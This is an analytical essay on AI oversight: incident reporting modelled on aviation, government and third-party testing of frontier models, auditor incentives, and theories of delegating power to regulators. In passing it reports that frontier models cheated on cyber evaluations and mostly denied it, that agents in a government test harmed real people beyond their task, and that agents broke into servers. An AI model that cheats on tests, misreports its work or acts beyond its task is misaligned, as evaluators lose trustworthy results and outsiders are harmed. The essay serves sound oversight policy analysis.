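For decades, aviation regulators have set deadlines for reporting safety problems and protected people who report them. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had started a programme the year before, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA cannot punish people who report, and it removes their names before sharing the reports.

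A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. If AI regulators copied this rule, it would probably protect Larkfield when a filter stopped its agents just in time, but not OpenAI after a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

Denmark's experience suggests that people file more reports when they are protected. In 2001 its parliament made aviation reports confidential and protected people who filed them from punishment, with exceptions such as gross negligence. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked in Danish air traffic control, controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The smaller increase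 is probably the fairer measure, because the new system also collected many minor events.

It is hard to show that more reports lead to fewer crashes. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but engines, collision warnings and pilot training also improved over that period. Reports also cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people encountered it and did not report it. They are most useful for discovering that a problem exists, such as a confusing runway sign that several crews have misread.

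AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. NASA receives reports from thousands of individuals at many airlines, so removing a name usually hides the person. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report about 40 cooperating agents might identify Larkfield without naming it. Pilots also report their own mistakes, whereas a developer reports on a product whose design and supervision it controls, so the public has a stronger reason to want the developer held responsible.

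CAISI resembles NASA in that it has no power to fine developers. But a company would want a legal guarantee that CAISI could not pass its report to the FTC, which can take the company to court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a body without regulatory powers as a basic part of a system's design. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mixed system with mandatory, voluntary and public reports. Under such a system, Larkfield might have to report a break-in to a regulator but could tell CAISI in confidence about a blocked attempt.

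### Investigating incidents and sharing the lessons

Investigators can explain an incident only if the evidence survives. NIST's practices call for developers to keep the model's weights and intermediate versions, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and records of actions that the system blocked. They also advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking those facts with models from a different family. If Larkfield simply deleted the 40 copies and restarted the run, nobody could establish why the copies had begun to cooperate.

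After the Hugging Face breach, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. GovAI considers the voluntary investigations of recent incidents useful, but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. EU law does not require an independent investigation or regular sharing of the lessons with other developers.

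GovAI proposes that lawmakers require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and governments would need more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. After an investigation, the developer would plan a fix, officials would check that the developer had carried it out, and other developers would learn the lessons. To encourage early and honest reports, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they come forward.

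Including near misses in incident reports could overwhelm a regulator. NIST tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. If Larkfield's agents carried out 200,000 tasks a day and one in 10,000 ended in a near miss, the company would file 7,300 reports a year. A regulator could ask for monthly counts of the routine cases and full reports only on new or severe ones. Until there was a common severity scale, though, it would have to rely on Larkfield to sort the cases.

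Independent investigators would also see valuable secrets, including details of attacks that still work. Strict security and a short public version of the report could reduce the risk of a leak. Investigations might also finish too late to be useful, since American air crash investigations often take a year or more and AI developers release new models every few months. But air crash investigators usually publish preliminary facts within about a month. Facts about an AI incident published that quickly would be early enough to help another developer, even if the full explanation came too late.

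Lawyers may resist an investigation for reasons unrelated to safety. National Law Review points out that NIST's practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with a lawyer out of court, and advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This could protect Larkfield in a lawsuit, but it would make the company less willing to give its findings to a regulator or a competitor.

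American aviation law offers a compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is separate from the FAA and cannot fine anyone. People suing for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence, but they can use other evidence to prove what happened. Under the same rule, an AI investigator could publish why Larkfield's agents entered the server without its report settling the supplier's lawsuit.

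Some arrangements for sharing lessons already exist. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incident reports it receives, without identifying the companies. An annual summary is slow, though, and it will contain only cases above the state's high threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum in which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and it is unclear how much the companies use it. Larkfield could use such a channel to warn competitors about cooperating agents within days, but the regulator would not find out unless someone also told it.

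## Government testing and outside auditors

A government that tests a model can find a danger before it causes an incident. Officials also choose the experiments, so they could run dozens of copies of Larkfield's model together for days even if the company had never done so. They would then have their own results to compare with the company's.

What testers learn depends on what the developer gives them. Suppose Larkfield's model refuses 194 of the 200 Harbour tasks with its safeguards on but completes 110 with them off. The first figure describes the protection in place when ordinary users run the model. The second describes what the model could do for someone who stole its weights, or for a Larkfield engineer who uses it without safeguards. Officials who received only the version with safeguards might conclude that the model was bad at hacking.

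Testers also need to know which version of the model they have. If Larkfield kept training it after handing it over, the test results would no longer describe the product the company released.

Testers need time because they get better at using a model as they learn how it behaves. If officials see a model break into a network, they have proof that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because another week or better tools might have changed the result. A rushed test is therefore more likely to give false reassurance than a false alarm.

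The developer's terms may also limit what officials can publish. If officials privately tell Larkfield about a flaw in its filter, Larkfield can fix it, but a competitor whose filter has the same flaw won't find out.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, the American testing centre, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of companies to five, not including Meta.

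The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. This gives the government an advantage over the developer in a few areas. For example, a company without access to nuclear secrets cannot easily tell whether its model's answer about a weapon is correct.

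The total does not measure how thorough the evaluations were. One might be a few days of standard questions and another a month of attempts to break the safeguards. The public could not easily check this, because the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

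CAISI's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list doesn't mention loss of human control, but the words "such as" leave room for it, and CAISI's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

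### Thirty days of early access

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave security agencies a larger role (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers take part voluntarily and can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

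In the order, the 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some accounts describe it as a review before public release, but the public may wait longer than 30 days. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could offer five days and still be taking part.

The length of the review was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to a tracker cited by the trade magazine R&D World. At that pace, a developer would often have its next model ready before a 90-day review ended. Even with 30-day reviews, if five developers each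 released a model every 49 days, officials would have about three models under review at any time.

The order covers only models that are good at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks might never qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if the reviews are too short to find the risks. It also notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results. A review could therefore give officials a reason to ask for documents.

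A developer may find it hard to refuse government testing. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the first eight weeks as an informal process in which the government applied pressure and developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. During those weeks, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. A company that saw this might well hand over its model even if no law required it.

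### The secret review framework

The framework for these reviews was due at the beginning of August. According to the news site Semafor, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, says the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI's website has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, which suggests that the instruction either did not cover foreign models or was no longer in force.

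The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Because the score determines whether a model is covered, a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fall just short of the threshold. Attackers could also learn from the tasks which methods the government considers most dangerous. Semafor's columnist argues that the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start on new tools for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts the government has much to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

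The main objection, made in the same column, is that governments do not approve medicines by secret methods or run secret car safety tests. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials are competent to evaluate the models. De Mooy is more concerned about fairness, because a developer cannot know whether its model will be covered, how long a review might last or how to challenge the result. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them, so it could favour some companies over their competitors.

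De Mooy suggests copying export controls. Those rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know their obligations while the government's assessment methods stay classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and report each year how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided.

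Publishing aggregate figures would address most of the concerns behind secrecy, because an attacker gains little from knowing that officials reviewed nine models in an average of 22 days. Deciding whether to publish results for individual models is harder. If the government announced that it had restricted Larkfield's model because of its hacking ability, foreign spies would know which weights to steal. But if it announced nothing, Larkfield could advertise that its model had completed a federal security review, and customers might take that as an endorsement without knowing what the review had measured.

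### AISI's access depends on two governments

Britain's AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, all in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

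According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, De Zoete also wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a much weaker claim than saying that AISI tests every important model. AISI also can't learn how well one company's safeguards work from a capability jump in another company's model.

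Parliament also had difficulty getting information. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had still not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one. Three days earlier, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. She also asked how confident the government was in the developers' own tests before release.

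On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra fits that account only if US agencies had already finished testing the model, or had at least allowed AISI's test.

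The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had withdrawn the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says that the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the restored access the next day and credited conversations between ministers and technology executives around a summit with King Charles. By December, AISI had published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

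AISI had lost and regained its access in about three weeks, without any change in British law. A British law requiring developers to submit models would protect that access if a company did not want to share them, but would protect it less if the US government forbade American companies to comply. An American company would then have to choose between breaking American rules and leaving the British market. The EU's legal power to evaluate models could run into the same conflict.

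### What AISI found in its own tests

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, the network had no planted route for an attacker to find. A model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the systems that held the fictional company's research. AISI published the results on 1 December.

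| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded on its first attempt and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model can pass the test reliably. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time.

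Repeating the test could not correct faults in the test network. The router had a configuration error that let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking through the outer machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and had turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation. No security staff were watching the network. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

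These limits make the test a poor guide to how easily the models could break into a real company, but the comparison between models is more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it presumably had the same router error to exploit. AISI also saw the two newer models carry out original security research, which its earlier test networks had never prompted. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. More money, better supporting software or a human guide might improve their performance.

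OpenAI could not have volunteered this result, because AISI had designed the test. Publishing the result also made it useful to people outside government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could cite it, without publishing instructions for an attack, when urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The centre also cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

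AISI's second finding affects how much anyone should trust such tests. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Suppose Larkfield's model completes a Harbour task by finding the answer in a file that an engineer left on the test computer. The score would overstate the model's hacking ability, and an evaluator who read only the score and the model's explanation would miss the problem.

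A test of five models on one kind of task cannot show how often models cheat in general. But the finding gives regulators a reason to ask for the logs as well as the developer's scores.

### When a government test goes wrong

Testing dangerous models is itself risky. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, far outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they misused it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how AISI designs its evaluations. By then AISI could resume most of its testing.

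AISI therefore needed some of the same controls that governments want from developers. But cutting off internet access can make a test less reliable, because a model might fail at an attack that it could carry out in real life, and it might detect that it is in a test. A regulator could use a simulated internet instead, but building a convincing one takes time, and a review may last only 30 days.

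### Audits of companies

An auditor examines a company's practices as well as its models. If AISI found that a disguised request gets past Larkfield's filter, an auditor could read the company's emails and test logs to find out whether Larkfield already knew, who approved the release, and whether the company followed its published safety framework. Governments with few technical staff can use auditors for work they could not do themselves.

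Illinois lawmakers have backed a legal requirement for AI developers to undergo audits. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither California bill became law that year.

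These designs solve different problems. A duty to undergo an audit stops Larkfield from refusing one. Enrolling auditors gives the state a list of them and a way to identify bad ones. A legal defence encourages developers to volunteer for audits, but it also makes a lenient certificate more valuable. If Larkfield could choose between two certifiers and either certificate would protect it in court, it would have a strong reason to choose the more lenient one. The Attorney General would have to find lax certifiers and withdraw their approval.

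The federal government has instead asked companies for promises. In September 2026, leading technology executives signed an agreement at the White House that *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) calls a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The executives committed to internal evaluations of models, independent external audits and oversight by company boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Audits may make boards more careful, because a board that receives an auditor's report can no longer claim ignorance. But the government learns only what the company or the auditor passes on, and a company can leave the agreement if it dislikes the results.

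### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can get a favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose experts disagree about Larkfield's 70 break-ins, and each of five qualified auditors has an independent 50% chance of thinking Larkfield should delay the release. If the state picked one at random, Larkfield would have a 50% chance of approval. If Larkfield could ask all five for their views before hiring one, it would have a 97% chance of finding one who would approve.

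Auditors may also soften their conclusions to keep a client. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so losing one could cost a specialist firm a large part of its income. An evaluator that charges nothing has a similar problem, because it cannot work without access. Rif Saurous of METR described this to California senators as "soft pressure". His account deserves weight because METR depends on such access, though he did not say that the pressure had changed a particular report.

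The second California panel's proposal that the state consider assigning auditors would at least partly remove both problems. The best evidence for it comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories in that system cut their pollution.

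The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to copy in AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether Larkfield's safeguards are adequate, because that is partly a matter of judgement. A state could still have a second team rerun a sample of the tests, provided Larkfield kept the same version of the model.

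California would also need enough auditors to assign. Random assignment could send Larkfield an auditor who had just left a competitor, so the state would have to exclude people with recent ties. It would then have to pay well enough to attract others, perhaps with money from a levy on developers. The law would have to guarantee auditors access, because otherwise Larkfield could accept the assigned auditor and show them only the tests with ordinary requests.

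### Evaluators inside companies

Some outsiders may soon work inside AI companies for longer periods. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. METR had already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and found weaknesses that the staff had missed.

A permanent evaluator could monitor models that a company never releases. At Larkfield, the evaluator might notice in April that engineers had begun running 40 copies together, ask to see the logs and suggest a test before the long training run began. An official who received quarterly summaries would find out too late to suggest the test. The evaluator could also see which experiments the company had decided not to run, which test results would not show.

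Bank supervisors have long worked this way, and they can come to share the outlook of the people they see every day. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but each new evaluator would need months to learn a company's systems. Companies would also worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors.

A pledge lets the company set terms that can greatly affect what a regulator learns. If Larkfield chooses the evaluator, can end the arrangement at any time and has to approve anything the evaluator publishes, a regulator might hear only about problems that Larkfield has already fixed. An evaluator with a fixed term and a legal right to contact the regulator could report the 70 break-ins in time for officials to ask for a delay.

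## Political control against technical expertise: the theory

An official who learns about Larkfield's 70 break-ins in time may still lack the authority to act on them. Elected politicians decide how independent a regulator is, meaning how far it may act without their approval. They want the regulator to know enough to make good decisions, but also want those decisions to match their own intentions.

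### Why legislators delegate

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran compare delegation to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. If Congress writes a detailed rule itself, its members have to learn the subject and trade favours to win a majority. If it gives the job to an agency, it saves that effort, but the officials may pursue goals of their own. Epstein and O'Halloran expect legislators to choose whichever better serves their political aims, above all re-election.

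Air safety suits delegation because it is highly technical, and because politicians get little credit when planes land safely but a lot of blame when one crashes. Politicians also want much the same thing as the officials they would delegate to. Tax is different because legislators can use it to reward particular companies, so they write the details themselves. One summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 listed 136 major provisions, only three of which gave substantive authority to the executive.

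The main risk of delegation is political drift, in which an agency departs from what the officials who empowered it wanted. According to McCubbins, the Jeffersonians already had this worry. They wanted Congress to write specific laws because they thought administrators with wide latitude to interpret a law would in effect be making it.

Keeping too much political control can also be dangerous. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the shared pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), describes the political background to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Contractors and supporters of human space flight wanted an early first launch, and Congress pressed NASA for one despite misgivings among the people running the programme. The shuttle went into regular operation even though its managers considered it unsafe.

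### Complaints instead of constant oversight

Legislators who delegate work to an agency have to find out what it is doing. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways to do this in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In a "police patrol", legislators look for problems themselves by examining a sample of the agency's work. With a "fire alarm", they give outsiders rights to see information, take part in the agency's decisions and challenge them, and then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, so a lack of patrols does not prove that it neglects oversight.

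Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, and legislators would object to 20 of them. If the legislators' staff have time to examine 50 decisions at random, they will find one of the 20 on average. If the people affected notice and report half of the 20, legislators will hear about ten, and the people complaining will have done most of the monitoring.

A fire alarm works only if legislators respond to it, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much less about when individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that alert them. Police patrols may also be more common than McCubbins and Schwartz's argument suggests. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that this oversight significantly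 affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for it.

Legislators who relied on complaints, or "fire alarms", to oversee an AI regulator would hear mostly that it was too strict, even if it was usually too lenient. Larkfield would complain to them the same day if officials demanded too many of its test logs, but hardly anyone outside the company would know if officials demanded too few.

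### How procedures decide whom an agency hears

Legislators can also influence an agency before it decides anything. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) argues that politicians write much of administrative law to keep control of policy. On this view, the right to comment on a draft rule makes the process fairer and also warns politicians what the agency is planning.

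*McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, an entry in Wikisum's archive of graduate students' political science notes, quotes the three scholars on how procedures help politicians control agencies. In their account, agencies have to collect and publish politically relevant information, which makes the threat of punishment more believable. Constituents and courts take on part of the work of enforcement. Procedures also make it harder for an agency to adopt a policy opposed by a group with procedural rights, so the agency has a reason to avoid such policies even without an order.

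Epstein and O'Halloran describe a dispute over military bases that shows how powerful a procedure can be. In 1976, members of Congress unhappy with a round of closures after the Vietnam War passed a law that required a full environmental impact statement before any base could close. The law still allowed closures, but it gave opponents time to organise, and no bases closed for about 12 years. When the Defense Department tried to shrink Loring Air Force Base in Maine, for example, opponents formed a "Save Loring Committee", the Senate voted to block the plan and the department gave up.

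Congress also changed how the Environmental Protection Agency makes rules. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) describes how the agency began with few procedural requirements for its air pollution rules. In 1977 Congress required it to keep a fuller written record and explain its intentions and reasons more clearly. McCubbins and colleagues see such procedures as an agreement made in advance. The legislators and president who pass a law know that each of them will later be tempted to push the agency away from the original bargain, so they set procedures that make this harder.

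The wording of a procedure can also affect which facts an agency learns, even if it doesn't dictate what the agency decides. Suppose a law required an AI regulator to consult "affected companies" before it changed a safety test. Larkfield's engineers would explain why the new test was impractical, and officials would spend weeks answering them. If the law said "affected companies and independent researchers", the officials might also hear that the test failed to cover disguised requests.

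### Bawn's model

*Political Control Versus Expertise* (Bawn 1995) models this choice for a group of legislators designing an agency's procedures. They face two kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about what a policy will achieve, such as whether a 30-day review is long enough to find a dangerous capability in an AI model. Political uncertainty is about what the agency will want to do with its freedom.

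The legislators choose the agency's expected preferences and its independence. As Wikisum explains, they influence its preferences through procedures that affect how strongly it hears each group, but they cannot predict the result exactly. They therefore choose an average and a spread for what the agency might want.

Suppose legislators want reviews to last 30 days, and their procedures leave the agency equally likely to prefer 20 days or 40. The average preference matches the legislators' goal, but each possible preference misses it by 10 days, so the average squared error is 100. Now suppose the procedures give developers more influence, so that the agency is equally likely to prefer 10 days or 30. The average squared error doubles to 200, of which 100 comes from the average being 10 days too short and 100 from the spread around that average.

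Stricter procedures could narrow the spread to between 28 and 32 days and cut the error to 4. But the agency then could not extend a review to 60 days if its testers discovered that 30 was far too short. More independence would let the agency use what it learned but make it less predictable. Bawn describes the legislature as trading "uncertainty about policy consequences for uncertainty about agency behavior".

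The best design depends on how uncertain legislators are about the technical questions and about the agency's aims. When the technical questions are hard and the agency's aims are fairly predictable, legislators should maximise technical competence. When they understand the policy well but don't trust the agency, they should maximise political control. In between, they should accept some of each.

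### A simplified example

The following formula is an illustration of the trade-off, much simpler than Bawn's own model. Let independence *y* run from 0, where the agency only follows instructions, to 1, where it acts entirely on its own judgement. *T* measures technical uncertainty and *P* measures political uncertainty. The legislature's loss is:

*T*(1 − *y*)² + *Py*²

Raising *y* slightly reduces the technical loss at a rate of 2*T*(1 − *y*) and increases the political loss at a rate of 2*Py*. The best choice is where these rates are equal, which gives:

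*y* = *T* / (*T* + *P*)

The best independence is 0.8 if *T* is 4 and *P* is 1, and 0.2 if the values are reversed. The table also shows a linear version, in which the loss is *T*(1 − *y*) + *Py*.

| Independence (*y*) | Squared loss, *T* = 4 and *P* = 1 | Squared loss, *T* = 1 and *P* = 4 | Linear loss, *T* = 4 and *P* = 1 | Linear loss, *T* = 1 and *P* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
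| 0.2 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

With a linear loss, the legislature should grant either full independence or none, because each extra bit of independence changes the loss by the same amount. When *T* is 4 and *P* is 1, the loss falls steadily until *y* reaches 1, and when *T* is 1 and *P* is 4, the loss is lowest at *y* = 0. If *T* and *P* are equal, every level of independence is equally good.

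The squared loss leads to a compromise unless *T* or *P* is zero. It fits a situation where the first bit of freedom lets an agency fix its worst mistakes and a little drift does almost no harm. The linear loss fits a situation where an agency gains as much from the last bit of freedom as from the first. Whether a legislature should compromise therefore depends on the shape of its losses as well as their size.

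Misjudging the uncertainties can greatly increase a legislature's loss. If it sets *y* at 0.2 because it thinks political uncertainty is the bigger problem, but *T* is actually 4 and *P* is 1, its loss is 2.60 instead of 0.80. Full independence would have produced a loss of 1.00 in the same case.

### When legislatures grant discretion

Epstein and O'Halloran studied 257 important American laws passed after the Second World War. They measured how much authority each law delegated to the executive and how tightly it constrained the agencies that received it. Congress delegated less and imposed more constraints when the president's party did not control it. Bawn's trade-off would predict this, since legislators have more reason to fear drift in an executive branch run by their opponents.

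Legislators should also delegate less when they know more themselves. In an earlier model by Epstein and O'Halloran, quoted by Wikisum, an agency gets very little discretion, whatever its preferences, when Congress has good technical information and strong powers to change policy later. In the simplified example, if the legislature's own research cut *T* from 4 to 1 while *P* stayed at 1, the best level of independence would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. A parliament that hired its own AI scientists might therefore give its regulator less freedom.

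Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that legislators are badly placed to check how an agency handles the subjects they delegate to it, because they tend to delegate those they lack the time or knowledge to handle themselves. Closer oversight could even make the agency less expert, if officials saw less point in mastering a subject when somebody else might make the decision.

### Why officials become experts

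In Bawn's model, an agency with more independence can put more knowledge into its decisions, but its officials must first acquire that knowledge. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why they would. They assume that learning takes effort and that much of what an official learns is worth more inside government than outside it. For example, an official who spends two years mastering an agency's records and procedures cannot sell most of that knowledge to another employer.

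Officials in their model are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about pay. The legislature decides how much discretion to give an official, who then decides whether to become an expert. The result of a policy depends partly on conditions that only an expert can see in advance. After the first period, the official can stay or leave for a better-paid job.

A simplified example shows why discretion matters. Suppose the result of a safety rule is a number. The legislature wants 0, and the official wants a slightly stricter result, 1. The result equals the official's choice plus a surprise equally likely to be −3, 0 or 3.

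If the legislature fixes the choice at 0, the result misses its target by 2 on average. If it gives full discretion to an official who knows the surprise in advance, the result is always 1, which misses the target by only 1, so the legislature is better off with a biased expert than with no expert. But if the official has discretion and does not know the surprise, the official's best choice is 1, and the result misses the legislature's target by 2.33 on average.

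An official who becomes an expert reduces their own average miss from 2 to 0, but only if they have discretion. If the legislature fixes the choice, knowing the surprise does not reduce the miss. Suppose the effort of learning counts as a loss of 3 on the same scale. Using the knowledge for one year gains the official 2, which is less than the effort, but using it for two years gains 4. The official will therefore learn only if the chance of keeping the job for the second year is above one half.

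Gailmard and Patty's full model has the same logic. Slackers never become experts and always leave, because discretion is worthless to them and the pay is better elsewhere. Zealots become experts and try to stay if their jobs are secure and the legislature will reward expertise with discretion. A legislature can therefore have either experts with strong views of their own, an arrangement Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", or no experts. Neutral experts who carry out any government's wishes appear in the model only if officials and legislators already agree.

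Officials will not acquire expertise if their jobs are too insecure, government pay is too far below outside pay, or learning takes too much effort. If officials and legislators disagree too much, the legislature would rather go without experts than trust them. Surprisingly, officials can also fail to learn in an agency where almost everyone is a zealot, because each official can leave the learning to a successor who cares just as much.

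The model fits some kinds of AI expertise better than others. Knowing how to run a classified evaluation is most useful in government, but skill at breaking a model's safeguards is valuable to Larkfield too. Officials might learn that skill without any promise of discretion, and then take it to a company. A regulator may therefore find it harder to keep its staff than to get them to learn.

### Findings that others can overrule or withhold

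In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials make policy, while an AI testing body may only report what it finds. The same reasoning suggests that testers who care about safety will work harder if their findings can affect a decision. In the example, suppose the official's job is secure for two years but superiors may overrule the official's informed choice, making the knowledge useless. Learning still takes effort valued at 3 and is worth 4 if superiors always accept the result, so the official will learn only if superiors accept it more than three quarters of the time.

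Politicians may sometimes be right to overrule experts. A tester can establish that a model completes 70 of 200 simulated attacks, but whether that risk justifies a six-month delay depends partly on values. Politicians have a better claim to make that judgment than to decide how many attacks succeeded.

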